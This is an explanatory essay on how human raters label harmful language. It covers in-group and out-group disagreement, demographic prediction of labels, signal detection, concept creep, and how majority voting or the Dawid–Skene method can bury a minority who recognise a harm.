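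Raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it would be to the group in question, and the team counted scores above 3 as toxic. On this measure, the in-group and out-group sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when only the in-group side finds the post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the out-group side does. The sample rating form shows the statement "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior". If LGBTQ+ raters considered this harmless and other raters called it toxic, that would be amplified harm.

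Out-group raters flagged more posts overall, so amplified harm was the commoner kind, but the balance varied from group to group:

| Group the post is about | Commoner disagreement | Total disagreement once a conversation is added |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | Missed harm | Falls |
| Black people | Amplified harm | Falls |
| Women | Amplified harm | Rises |
| LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm | Rises |
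| Jewish people | Amplified harm | Rises |
| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | Roughly equal | Rises |

Where disagreement rose, it was mainly because out-group raters missed more harm when they saw the statement in a conversation. Overall, though, amplified harm was still more common than missed harm.

The idea that out-group raters see too little harm because they lack the concepts fits the results for posts about Asian people, but not those for posts about women or about Black, LGBTQ+ and Jewish people. For these groups, replacing out-group raters with in-group raters would have removed more toxic labels than it added. A missing concept can still lead to amplified harm, for instance if a rater doesn't know that a community has reclaimed a slur, but so can caution. The form asked about harm to the group, so out-group raters had to guess how other people would react, and some may have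 preferred to err on the safe side.

The words "missed" and "amplified" are also accurate only if the in-group side is right. Suvarna and colleagues treat its labels as correct, though they acknowledge that any group's average hides a range of views. Their in-group raters were also not a cross-section of each group. For example, nine in ten of the Jewish raters were men. The posts were in English, and the raters lived in the United States. Because the posts were synthetic and deliberately balanced, the rates of disagreement may differ a good deal from those on a real platform.

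### How much of the disagreement is chance?

Two panels of three raters could disagree nearly as often as the observed 27.5 per cent even if both came from the same group. Suppose the group splits 60 to 40 on half the posts in a dataset, which are contested, and 90 to 10 on the rest, which are clearer. If each panel decides by majority vote, two panels from this group will disagree on about 46 per cent of the contested posts and 5 per cent of the clearer ones, or about a quarter of all posts.

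The individual raters in this example would have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.34. In ModelCitizens, agreement ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, so the example is plausible. Measuring the chance component properly would require two separate in-group panels to label the same posts, a comparison Suvarna and colleagues did not report.

However, chance alone should produce missed harm and amplified harm in equal amounts, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a group difference than the 27.5 per cent figure. The distributions of in-group and out-group ratings also differed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.01).

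Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts, using the in-group labels as the correct answers. Accuracy was 75.2 per cent with in-group labels, 72.3 per cent with out-group labels and 74.9 per cent with a majority vote of both. Training on in-group labels rather than the majority vote gained only about two posts, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer them to the mixture. The gain over out-group labels was about 19 posts, which is larger but still not very large for a test of this size.

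Existing moderation tools did worse, with 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's moderation service and 58.6 per cent for Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer. Suvarna and colleagues suggest this may be because the tools rely too much on out-group labels. But the tools mostly erred by missing posts that in-group raters found toxic, and out-group raters flagged more posts than in-group raters did. Relying on out-group labels would be more likely to make a tool flag too many posts, so something else probably explains these misses.

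### Predicting what one rater will say

All these studies compare groups, so they don't show how a particular rater will label a post. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring something about an individual from a group average.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing a rater's demographic group helps a model predict that rater's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters. Their basic model had one part that all raters shared and a small separate part for each rater. A second version added a part for each demographic group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third did the same but shuffled the raters among the groups. If demographics carry useful information, the second version should predict labels better than the third.

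The differences in score between the basic model, the model with real groups and the model with shuffled groups were not statistically significant for any group of raters. For labels by women, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels, compared with 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For labels by men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 in the same order.

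Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels, so knowing the rater's gender as well may have been redundant. They also point out that the comments were toxic in many different ways, and that they would expect a rater's group to matter more for comments about that group.

The first objection looks weaker after *Beyond Demographics*, in which Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the labels of raters who were not in the model's training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters had judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They trained Llama 3, Meta's open language model, to predict individual labels. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a number identifying the rater.

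For new texts and familiar raters, the demographic details helped a little and the identifying number helped much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. For unfamiliar raters, the details barely improved on the text alone, even though the model had no earlier labels from these raters that could have made the details redundant. The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people with an unusual combination of traits. If a dataset contains only one Latina college graduate in her early forties, for example, those details identify her much as a name would.

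A pattern can exist even if a model fails to learn it. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that describing a rater to a language model in more detail can reduce the model's agreement with human labels. This may reveal more about the model's stereotypes than about the raters. Conventional statistics avoid this problem.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied such statistics to four datasets of harmful language, with more than 205,000 labels from over 8,000 raters. Their method adjusts for some people being stricter than others. Without this adjustment, a few very strict women who label hundreds of posts each could make women in general look strict. With it, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect on its own in two of the datasets, one on offensiveness and one on hate speech. An earlier analysis that did not make the adjustment found demographic differences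 in the offensiveness data.

Most of the reliable effects in these two datasets came from the posts themselves, such as the number of words with negative sentiment. Raters' characteristics mattered only in combination with one another or with features of the text. In the offensiveness data, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, but the opposite was true among liberals, so a comparison by age alone would have shown little. In a third dataset, women tended to give higher toxicity ratings than men to posts containing slurs about prostitution.

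Even these effects are not very stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one large dataset into two similar halves that had labelled the same posts, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Another effect, involving Hindu raters and non-standard words, arose because those raters happened to receive more posts containing such words. However, the study's method is deliberately strict and could have discarded some real but small effects.

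*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses a different method and finds more support for the role of demographics. It looks for posts on which raters split into opposing camps, then tests whether raters' demographic groups partly explain the split. In data on toxicity and hate speech, ethnicity and gender consistently helped explain these splits, even when a group had supplied few of the labels.

### How a group difference can be real but uninformative

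These findings are compatible. In the study by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found the anti-Black posts more offensive on average than white raters did. Yet if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups. The difference was also measured on posts about race, and it would be smaller still in a dataset mostly about other subjects, such as football.

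A hermeneutical gap could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 30 per cent of in-group raters and 10 per cent of out-group raters have the concept needed to recognise a certain harm, and that only they flag posts containing it. In-group raters are then three times as likely to flag these posts. But the best guess about any individual in either group is still that she will not flag them, so knowing her group doesn't improve the guess. Her labels on a few similar posts would show whether she does.

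Orlikowski and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a rater's own record helped predict their ratings and demographic details mostly didn't. This shows that weak demographic prediction isn't evidence against a gap. It isn't evidence that missing concepts are the cause either, because any stable opinion or habit would have the same effect.

The difference between the groups would still affect the labels. With three raters per post and a majority vote, an in-group panel in this example would flag the harm about 22 per cent of the time and an out-group panel about 3 per cent, so even the in-group panel would miss most of the harm.

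Demographic information can therefore be useful even if it predicts individuals badly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that raters' agreement with the majority label may differ significantly between demographic groups. Designers can discover such differences only if they know the raters' demographics. Gauch and Jurgens (2025) helped develop NUTMEG, a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels but keep systematic disagreement. It would presumably keep the labels of a rater who has the relevant concept only if enough raters with similar backgrounds agreed with her.

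## When raters miss a harm, do they lack a concept or hold a different opinion?

A rater who marks a remark as acceptable when others find it harmful may not see the harm, or she may see it and think it too slight to flag. Explaining the harm to her would help only if she hadn't seen it.

Existing ways of sorting bad labels by cause don't separate these possibilities well. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They identify five sources of trouble:

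- error: the rater did not follow the instructions
- ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer
- impossibility: the item does not contain enough information
- subjectivity: the answer depends on unstated values, beliefs or assumptions
- identity: the designers wanted answers from a different kind of rater, for example from people and not from an AI system

A missing concept isn't on the list. The raters at the imaginary firm of 1973 followed clear instructions and knew what had been said, so their mistake would probably be classed as subjectivity or identity. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions or a better set of labels for subjectivity, and removing raters for identity. A designer could therefore dismiss people who only needed an explanation.

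Harvey and colleagues advise designers to find the source of a problem before fixing it, for instance by giving raters the same items again later. They cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found such a check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. The check would expose careless raters, because their answers change, but it could miss a rater who lacks a concept and gives the same wrong answer every time.

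### Separating ability from strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say "yes". Applied to labelling, the theory assumes that every remark gives a rater some impression of harm, strong or weak. Harmful remarks tend to give stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The rater flags a remark if the impression is stronger than a threshold, called her criterion. Two raters with the same impressions can have different thresholds.

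The rater's ability is the distance between the average impression she gets from harmful remarks and the average she gets from harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart at all. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but the labels allow an estimate:

d′ = z(share of harmful remarks flagged) − z(share of harmless remarks flagged)

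Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 30 per cent becomes −0.52. Suppose that three groups of raters each label 100 harmful and 100 harmless remarks:

| Group | Harmful remarks flagged | Harmless remarks flagged | Total flags | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 110 | 1.4 |
| B | 50 | 8 | 58 | 1.4 |
| C | 35 | 30 | 65 | 0.1 |

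Groups A and B are equally good at recognising harm, but B has a higher threshold for flagging it. If B lowered its threshold until it flagged 30 harmless remarks, as A does, it would also flag about 81 of the harmful ones. Group C flags slightly more remarks than B but chooses them almost at random. To catch 80 harmful remarks, it would also have to flag about 76 harmless ones. Telling raters to lower their threshold would help B but do almost nothing for C, and counting flags alone would not reveal this difference.

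Raters without the relevant concept should look like group C, provided that the designer tests that harm separately. The raters of 1973 would seem excellent on harmful remarks in general, and the problem would appear only in the 40 harassing remarks. Even on those, extremely strict raters would have given the same labels. Asking for a score from 1 to 5 would help tell the two kinds of rater apart, because a strict rater who noticed something wrong could give the dinner invitation a 2 and the ordinary office talk a 1.

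### Who decides which remarks are harmful?

This calculation needs an answer key, but people disagree about the answers. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comments on women's looks and 100 remarks about the weather. One group of raters flags 80 of the comments on looks, a second group flags 15, and both flag 10 of the remarks about the weather. If the comments on looks are harmful, the first group has a d′ of about 2.1 and the second about 0.2, so the second group seems to have a gap. If they are harmless, the first group has raised 90 false alarms and the second only 25. So the same labels can be evidence that the second group is ignorant or that the first is oversensitive.

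Harvey and colleagues point out that designers would not need raters if they already had the true answer for every item. Designers can ask experts for reference labels, but this works only if the experts have the concept. They can also treat in-group labels as correct, as the ModelCitizens team did, but this assumes that in-group raters recognise harm better, so they can't use the results to show it.

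### Knowing history and recognising racism

Some psychologists have got round part of this problem by testing what people know about the past, where answers can be checked. Their "Marley hypothesis", named after Bob Marley, is that white Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about past racism. Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, gave students a quiz on Black history and asked them about racism today. The quiz mixed well-documented events with plausible ones the researchers had made up, so that students couldn't get full marks by believing every story about racism.

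The published study had 199 white and 74 Black students, according to Lynch (2013). Nelson (2010), in *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity*, the dissertation it was based on, gives more detail on slightly larger groups of 230 and 79. On statements about racist events, Black students confidently accepted 75 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the invented ones. White students accepted 50 per cent and 31 per cent. The average d′ was 1.44 for Black students and 0.62 for white students. (These are averages of individual scores, so they differ a little from a d′ calculated from the group percentages.) So the Black students knew more and were no more gullible. The published abstract says that white students "did not discriminate historical fact from fiction", which seems too strong given their d′ of 0.62.

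The students also rated 14 situations from 1 (not at all due to racism) to 7 (certainly due to racism). Nine were about institutions and policies, such as universities ending affirmative action. The other five were isolated incidents, such as a restaurant server attending to all the white customers first. On average, Black students rated the institutional cases 5.31 and white students rated them 3.76. For the isolated incidents, the averages were 5.86 and 4.87.

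Differences in historical knowledge statistically accounted for about a fifth of the racial difference on institutional cases and a quarter of the difference on isolated ones, so most of the difference had some other source. Within each race, students who knew more about past racism also tended to see more institutional racism (r = 0.29 for white students and 0.26 for Black students), which suggests that knowledge wasn't merely a proxy for race. Knowledge of positive events in Black history, such as inventions, had no significant relationship with how much racism students perceived.

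These results are weaker evidence about the present than about the past, because there is no answer key for the 14 situations. Whether a university acts in a racist way by ending affirmative action is politically controversial, and the study can't show that the Black students judged it more accurately. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already consider racism important may read more about its history, and people who are proud of their country may avoid reading about it. White students who were prouder of being American tended to know less about past racism (r = −0.33).

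Other researchers have repeated the study with mixed results. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern among Black and white students at a single, racially diverse university. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, 2019) did not find it in two attempts at a different institution in another region. Black and white students there did not differ significantly in their knowledge of past racism, so this knowledge couldn't explain why they perceived different amounts of racism today.

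This failure counts against the idea that white Americans everywhere know less about past racism, but less clearly against the idea that knowledge affects how much racism people perceive. The two replications, with 228 white and 192 Black students in total, also found racial differences in perceived racism that were only about a quarter to a half as large as the original ones. This is roughly what we would expect if knowledge contributed to the difference, but a handful of universities is too few to tell, since they may differ in many other ways.

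*Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) reports two studies with 463 participants, in which white Republicans knew less about past racism than white Democrats and perceived less racism today. Two raters who seem to differ in political opinion may therefore differ partly in what they know. But it may equally be that people mostly learn the history that suits their politics.

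### What happens when people learn the history

Experiments can show whether knowledge changes people's judgements. In an earlier study that Nelson describes in her dissertation, white participants who read about real government wrongdoing against Black Americans, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, then found a new anti-Black conspiracy more plausible than did participants who read about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair or read nothing. But the reading may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. Signal detection can distinguish these effects only if the test includes both kinds of story.

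Bonam and colleagues also taught some participants about the history of American housing policy, and these participants then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. Fang and White (2020), in *Historical Information and Beliefs About Racial Inequality*, ran a similar experiment on two much larger samples of American adults (702 and 2,570 people). One group read three paragraphs on how the National Housing Act of 1934 restricted mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Another read about how the G.I. Bill of 1944 gave white veterans far more help than Black veterans, and a third read nothing.

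Readers of either text became more likely to believe that racial inequality exists and that discrimination is its main cause. The effect was strongest among white Republicans and Independents. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such people see little racism only because they are determined not to. However, the texts attributed today's inequality to past discrimination, and the questions measured whether readers believed this. Some readers may have accepted the claim without becoming able to recognise new cases themselves.

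Teaching can also backfire. In *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) gave some of their 243 participants a lesson on racism in the history of American voting policy. The lesson worked best on Black and white participants who reported low levels of racial identity, but white participants with a strong racial identity perceived less racism after it. Ignorance alone can't explain that drop, because the lesson gave them more knowledge of racism. They may have been refusing the lesson in something like Pohlhaus's sense, or they may have found it one-sided.

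All of these studies teach or test facts rather than concepts. Someone may know that banks refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods but still think of racism only as personal dislike, and so see little relevance in that fact today. The Marley studies make it plausible that some people miss harms because of what they don't know, but they don't measure how often raters miss harms because they lack a concept.

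### Can a rater be wrong about sexism?

Saying that a rater missed a harm assumes that the harm exists. Perspectivists in language technology are wary of that assumption. They want designers to keep raters' differing labels on subjective tasks, because the labels may reflect different but legitimate readings. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that this approach treats every position on sexism or racism as equally valid. In their view, offence is subjective but sexism and racism are not.

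On one account, offence is something like moral outrage or disgust, and only the person who feels it knows how strong it is. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at someone burning the American flag, and neither is mistaken. Sexism depends on stereotypes that exist in a culture whatever a particular reader feels about them, and researchers can catalogue these stereotypes. "Women need to be protected" contains one even if a reader finds it gallant, and so does the apparent compliment that Asian people are high achievers. On this account, a rater who isn't offended by these statements has made no mistake, but a rater who says they contain no stereotype is wrong.

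Perspectivism still has advantages. If a platform wants to know which users a post will upset, raters' own reactions are the right data. Keeping every label also preserves the answer of a rater who is the only one with the relevant concept. Perspectivists also don't have to claim to know the true answer when people disagree. Cercas Curry and colleagues accuse this approach of being blind to marginalisation, which seems unfair to some of its supporters. They quote Akhtar and colleagues as calling judgements of hate speech "quite subjective", but Akhtar and colleagues were trying to model the opinions of hate speech victims in particular.

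Perspectivism has more trouble with the firm of 1973. The firm's raters all labelled the dinner invitation acceptable, so there is no minority view to keep. If someone who has the concept of harassment joins them, perspectivism keeps her label but also treats the others' labels as alternative perspectives on harassment. That is odd, because people who have never heard of the concept have no dissenting opinion about it, just as someone who doesn't know the offside rule has no dissenting opinion about whether a footballer was offside.

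The alternative also has a problem with the 1973 case. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that the truth about a stereotype or norm is "given by the cultural and temporal context a statement is made in". If this means that a remark is sexist only when the society of the time would recognise it as sexist, then raters in 1973 missed nothing, and nobody could discover that a whole society had been wrong about what was sexist. A more charitable reading is that the culture supplies the stereotype, whether or not people object to it. On that reading, "Wear that skirt again tomorrow, it makes my day" could have been sexist in 1973, because it treats a woman's looks as part of her job.

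But the dinner invitation contains no obvious stereotype. It is harmful because the man inviting the woman also decides on her transfer. Checking for stereotypes would miss this harm, and would also flag posts that quote a stereotype to attack it. So even if raters can be wrong about harm, the presence of a stereotype is not a reliable way to tell when they are.

Differences between raters' labels also don't show that some raters are more competent. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite Larimore's study as evidence that white raters are far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. That conclusion follows only if we already assume the Black raters' labels are correct. Sap and colleagues found that Black and white raters differed over how offensive anti-Black posts were, but not significantly over how racist they were. This fits the claim that offence varies with identity,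 but doesn't support the claim that Black raters are better at detecting racism, at least in those posts.

Cercas Curry and colleagues also mention that people may avoid calling a statement sexist or racist if they agree with it, in case others call them sexist or racist too. This complicates the signal detection test, because a rater might recognise a kind of sexism but set a much higher threshold for labelling it because she agrees with it. Her d′ for that kind would be low, as if she lacked the concept.

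Dividing the judgement into parts helps distinguish ignorance from disagreement. With the dinner invitation, a rater might ask whether the man controls the transfer, whether he is hinting that it depends on dinner, whether that would wrong the woman, and whether the firm should flag the remark. She can simply be mistaken about the first two. The last depends partly on what the labels are for, and well-informed people can disagree about it. Philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts about wrongs, but a rater who hasn't noticed the hint hasn't yet formed an opinion about the wrong. If she describes the hint accurately and still doesn't flag the remark, she probably holds a different opinion.

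Cercas Curry and colleagues propose a simpler division, in which raters label sexism or racism separately from how offensive they find a post. This would stop a rater from answering "not sexist" when she only means "it doesn't bother me". They also suggest letting raters say they don't have the lived experience to judge an item. That could help raters who know their limits, but people who lack a concept often won't know they lack it.

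### Concepts that stretch too far

Raters can also see harm where there is none, or where it is too slight to count. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had gradually widened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Researchers on bullying, for example, first studied repeated and deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. They later applied the concept to adults at work and to behaviour online, and some relaxed the requirements that the aggression be repeated or deliberate.

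Haslam did not think every such change was a mistake, and he attributed the trend to a growing sensitivity to harm. But he worried that people might come to treat ordinary troubles as illness or injury and to think of themselves as victims. This matters for raters because people begin to object to things they used to accept both when they discover a harm and when they stretch a word, so the history of a concept may look much the same from outside in either case.

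In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed that a category can widen without anybody deciding to widen it. Participants saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then made blue dots rarer, until they were 6 per cent of the total. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned or paid to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the category shrank.

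The effect also appeared with faces and research proposals. As threatening faces became rare, people saw milder ones as threatening, and as unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more borderline ones. In signal detection terms, at least part of this looks like a moving threshold. People could start saying "blue" more often without getting any better or worse at telling blue from purple.

Something similar could happen to raters. On a platform that had already removed most open abuse, they might start to flag remarks they would once have passed. In a dataset like ToxiREX, where a model had first filtered out conversations that seemed harmless, raters might instead become less likely to flag borderline comments. The experiments on dots don't directly support either prediction, but both suggest that a rater's labels may depend on what else is in the batch.

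Levari and colleagues did not claim that people should always keep their categories fixed. A shopper can reasonably settle for speckled bananas when there are few yellow ones, but a radiologist shouldn't start calling healthy tissue a tumour because tumours have become rare. To decide whether a rater is more like the shopper or the radiologist, we need some idea of what the category is for. Researchers can measure the colour of a dot without asking anyone's opinion, but they cannot measure the ethics of a research proposal or the harm in a remark that way.

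### Telling a new harm from a stretched word

A designer can at least check for drifting thresholds by putting the same 40 disputed remarks into two batches, one full of open abuse and the other nearly free of it. If raters flag the disputed remarks much more often in the second batch, their labels depend partly on the other remarks in the batch. Similar rates in both batches would be less informative, since the raters of 1973 would have called the dinner invitation harmless in either one.

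Pairs of nearly identical items would be more informative. In one version, the invitation to dinner to discuss the transfer comes from the man who decides on transfers. In the other, it comes from a colleague who has applied for a transfer himself and wants to compare notes. A rater who understands sexual harassment should usually treat the two differently, while one who has merely become more suspicious would tend to flag both. If she flags 90 per cent of the invitations from men with power over the transfer and 10 per cent of the others, her d′ is about 2.6. If she flags 90 and 85 per cent, it is about 0.2.

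This test has correct answers, because the designers wrote the pairs and know who controls the transfer. But it shows only that raters can identify a certain kind of remark. They could also learn to identify remarks by left-handed people, and that would not make those remarks harmful. Someone must also have thought of the distinguishing feature before writing the pairs, and the firm of 1973 had not.

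Evidence that the remarks damage people would have to come from outside the labels. Harvey and colleagues describe a check called predictive validity, which tests whether labels predict other things they should. If a newly recognised kind of remark is harmful, we would expect people who often receive it to leave their jobs or fall ill, for example, more often than similar people who don't. If raters have only stretched a word to cover trivial cases, those cases should show little or no such effect.

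Even this evidence needs care, because a concept can change the experience it describes. Someone who learns to regard a clumsy remark as abuse may be more distressed by it afterwards, which is close to what worried Haslam. Effects that appear before people have the concept are more convincing. Wood's arm pain and resignation, for example, came before the term "sexual harassment". But few harms have such clear effects. A single demeaning remark may have no measurable effect, and some people would still say it wronged the person who heard it.

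## Can more labels from the same raters reveal what most of them cannot see?

Designers who distrust a label often collect more labels for the same item. This works well when raters make unrelated mistakes. If most raters lack the same concept, a larger panel will usually give the same wrong answer with more confidence. The extra labels can sometimes reveal a minority who see something the others don't.

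### Random error and shared error

Suppose a remark deserves a 4 on a five-point scale of harm, but raters give it a 2 on average because most of them don't see what is wrong with it. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four raters and 0.1 for 100. Adding raters therefore makes the average more likely to fall close to 2. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, such as those of a tired rater or one who clicked the wrong button, but it doesn't remove an error that the raters share.

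The French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result about votes in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each independently has the same probability p of being right. If p is greater than one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time in a group of five and 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) proves the limit by showing that the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half, as the group grows.

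The same proof shows that if p is less than one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong, because the share of correct votes still approaches p as the group grows. With p = 0.4, the majority in a group of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 only 2 per cent.

Raters who work alone and never meet may still fail the independence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who don't influence one another can make correlated errors, and shared concepts are one cause. A later version of the theorem allows for such causes. It implies that, leaving ties aside, a very large group correctly judges the kinds of case that its individual members get right more often than wrong, and misjudges the others. At the imaginary firm of 1973, a very large panel would label 960 of the 1,000 remarks correctly and miss all 40 of the kind that Carmita Wood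 might have heard.

### When one rater in ten has the concept

Now suppose a few of the firm's raters are concept-holders, who can recognise sexual harassment. They flag a harassing remark with probability 0.9, and everyone else flags it with probability 0.1. All raters flag a harmless remark with probability 0.1, through carelessness or for other reasons. The firm draws raters at random from a large pool.

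If a share h of the pool has the concept, the probability that a randomly chosen rater flags a harassing remark is

0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

This exceeds one half only when h does. So concept-holders have to make up more than half of the pool before a larger panel helps them win the vote:

| Concept-holders in the pool | Labels that flag a harassing remark | Majority of 5 flags it | Majority of 101 flags it |
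|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | Almost never |
| 10% | 18% | 4% | Almost never |
| 30% | 34% | 22% | Almost never |
| 40% | 42% | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 58% | 65% | 95% |

With 10 per cent concept-holders, a single rater is more likely to flag the harassing remark than a majority of five. The firm might nevertheless conclude that bigger panels improve its data, because they make fewer mistakes on the 860 ordinary remarks:

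| Raters per remark | Harassing remarks missed (of 40) | Ordinary remarks wrongly flagged (of 860) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 86 |
| 3 | 37 | 24 |
| 5 | 38 | 7 |
| 101 | 40 | 0 |

The total number of errors falls from about 119 to 40, but the firm misses more harassment at every step.

### Counting flags instead of taking a vote

A majority vote discards information about how often raters flag each remark. In the pool where 10 per cent of raters hold the concept, 18 per cent of labels flag a harassing remark and 10 per cent flag an ordinary one. With enough labels, the firm could detect that difference even though only a minority of raters flag the harassing remark.

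A team that knows the usual flag rate is 10 per cent needs about 130 labels on a remark. An ordinary remark would then get about 13 flags and a harassing one about 23. A standard test (two-sided, at the 5 per cent level) would pick out the harassing remark 80 per cent of the time.

Datasets rarely have that many labels per item. Most benchmarks collect three to five, according to Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). Kohli used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and trained models on smaller samples of those judgements. Three judgements per item gave only about half of the possible improvement in predicting which items people disagree about, while 20 gave 89 per cent and 50 gave 98 per cent. The task did not involve harm, and the exact numbers would differ elsewhere, but the main reason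 should carry over, which is that a few raters are enough to estimate what most people think, while estimating a small minority's share takes many more.

Collecting 130 labels on each of the 900 remarks that aren't openly abusive would take 117,000 labels. The test would pick out about 32 of the 40 harassing remarks, along with roughly 20 ordinary ones that got extra flags by chance. Someone would still have to read the list and work out what the 32 have in common.

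If the firm already suspected that invitations from managers were a problem, it could pool the labels on all 40 remarks, and four labels per remark would be more than enough. But to group those remarks, the firm would need something very close to the missing concept. The labels would also have to come from many different people. If the same three raters label everything, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of them has the concept. The firm would need 29 raters to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who does.

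A cheaper approach is to have the same few dozen raters label all 900 remarks and to record who flagged what. Two raters who have the concept would both flag about 41 remarks, compared with about 17 if their flags were unrelated. Two raters without the concept would both flag about nine, as expected by chance. The firm could therefore discover that a few of its raters see a pattern, even though they are outvoted every time.

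None of this works if no rater in the pool has the concept. Every rater then flags harassing and ordinary remarks with the same probability, 0.1, so the labels for the two kinds of remark differ only by chance, and neither more labels nor a better statistical method could tell them apart.

Even when the labels reveal a minority, they don't show whether it is right. Suppose 10 per cent of raters object to any mention of food at work and flag 90 per cent of such remarks, while everybody else flags 10 per cent. Then 18 per cent of the labels on remarks about food will be flags, and the objectors will agree with one another just as the raters who have the concept do, so the two datasets will look identical.

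Collecting more labels doesn't make disagreement go away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more people rate the pair. More labels make it easier to tell lasting disagreement from noise, but they don't explain why raters disagree.

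### Giving reliable raters more weight

Designers can give more weight to raters who seem reliable instead of counting every vote equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method, which estimates the correct labels and the raters' error rates together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two repeated steps. The first uses the current estimate of each item's true label to estimate how often each rater gives each answer to each kind of item. The second uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful. Designers usually start with something like the majority vote and repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing.

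Collecting more labels from the same raters can work very well when they make different mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of whom did worse than chance. With five labels per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 94.4 per cent of the true labels, compared with 87.3 per cent for majority vote.

The method has more trouble when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose one concept-holder and nine other raters label 100 openly abusive remarks, 100 harassing ones and 100 ordinary ones. All ten raters flag 90 of the abusive remarks. The concept-holder also flags 90 harassing remarks and 10 ordinary ones, while the others flag 10 of each. Since the majority flags only the abusive remarks, the method starts by treating the other 200 as harmless.

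The method then estimates that the concept-holder, the only rater who can see the problem, wrongly flags 50 per cent of harmless remarks (100 of 200), while the others wrongly flag 10 per cent. A flag from one of the others therefore multiplies the odds that a remark is harmful by nine (0.9/0.1), while a flag from her multiplies them by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). When she flags a harassing remark and eight of the other nine do not, the method rates the remark as almost certainly harmless.

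*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that models of this kind define a reliable rater as one who agrees with the consensus. The paper proposes a model for Community Notes, the system in which X users rate one another's corrections to posts, that separates a rater's ideology from her ability to judge quality. This would help if raters agreed only because they shared a political side. But such a model might also treat agreement among raters who have the relevant concept as ideology, and discount it.

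The Dawid–Skene method can sometimes detect a hidden minority. If ten of 100 raters had the concept, and all 100 labelled every item in a batch with no open abuse, the agreement among those ten would be the only pattern in the data. The method could find that pattern and give no weight to the other 90 raters. It would also classify remarks about food as harmful if ten raters objected to them.

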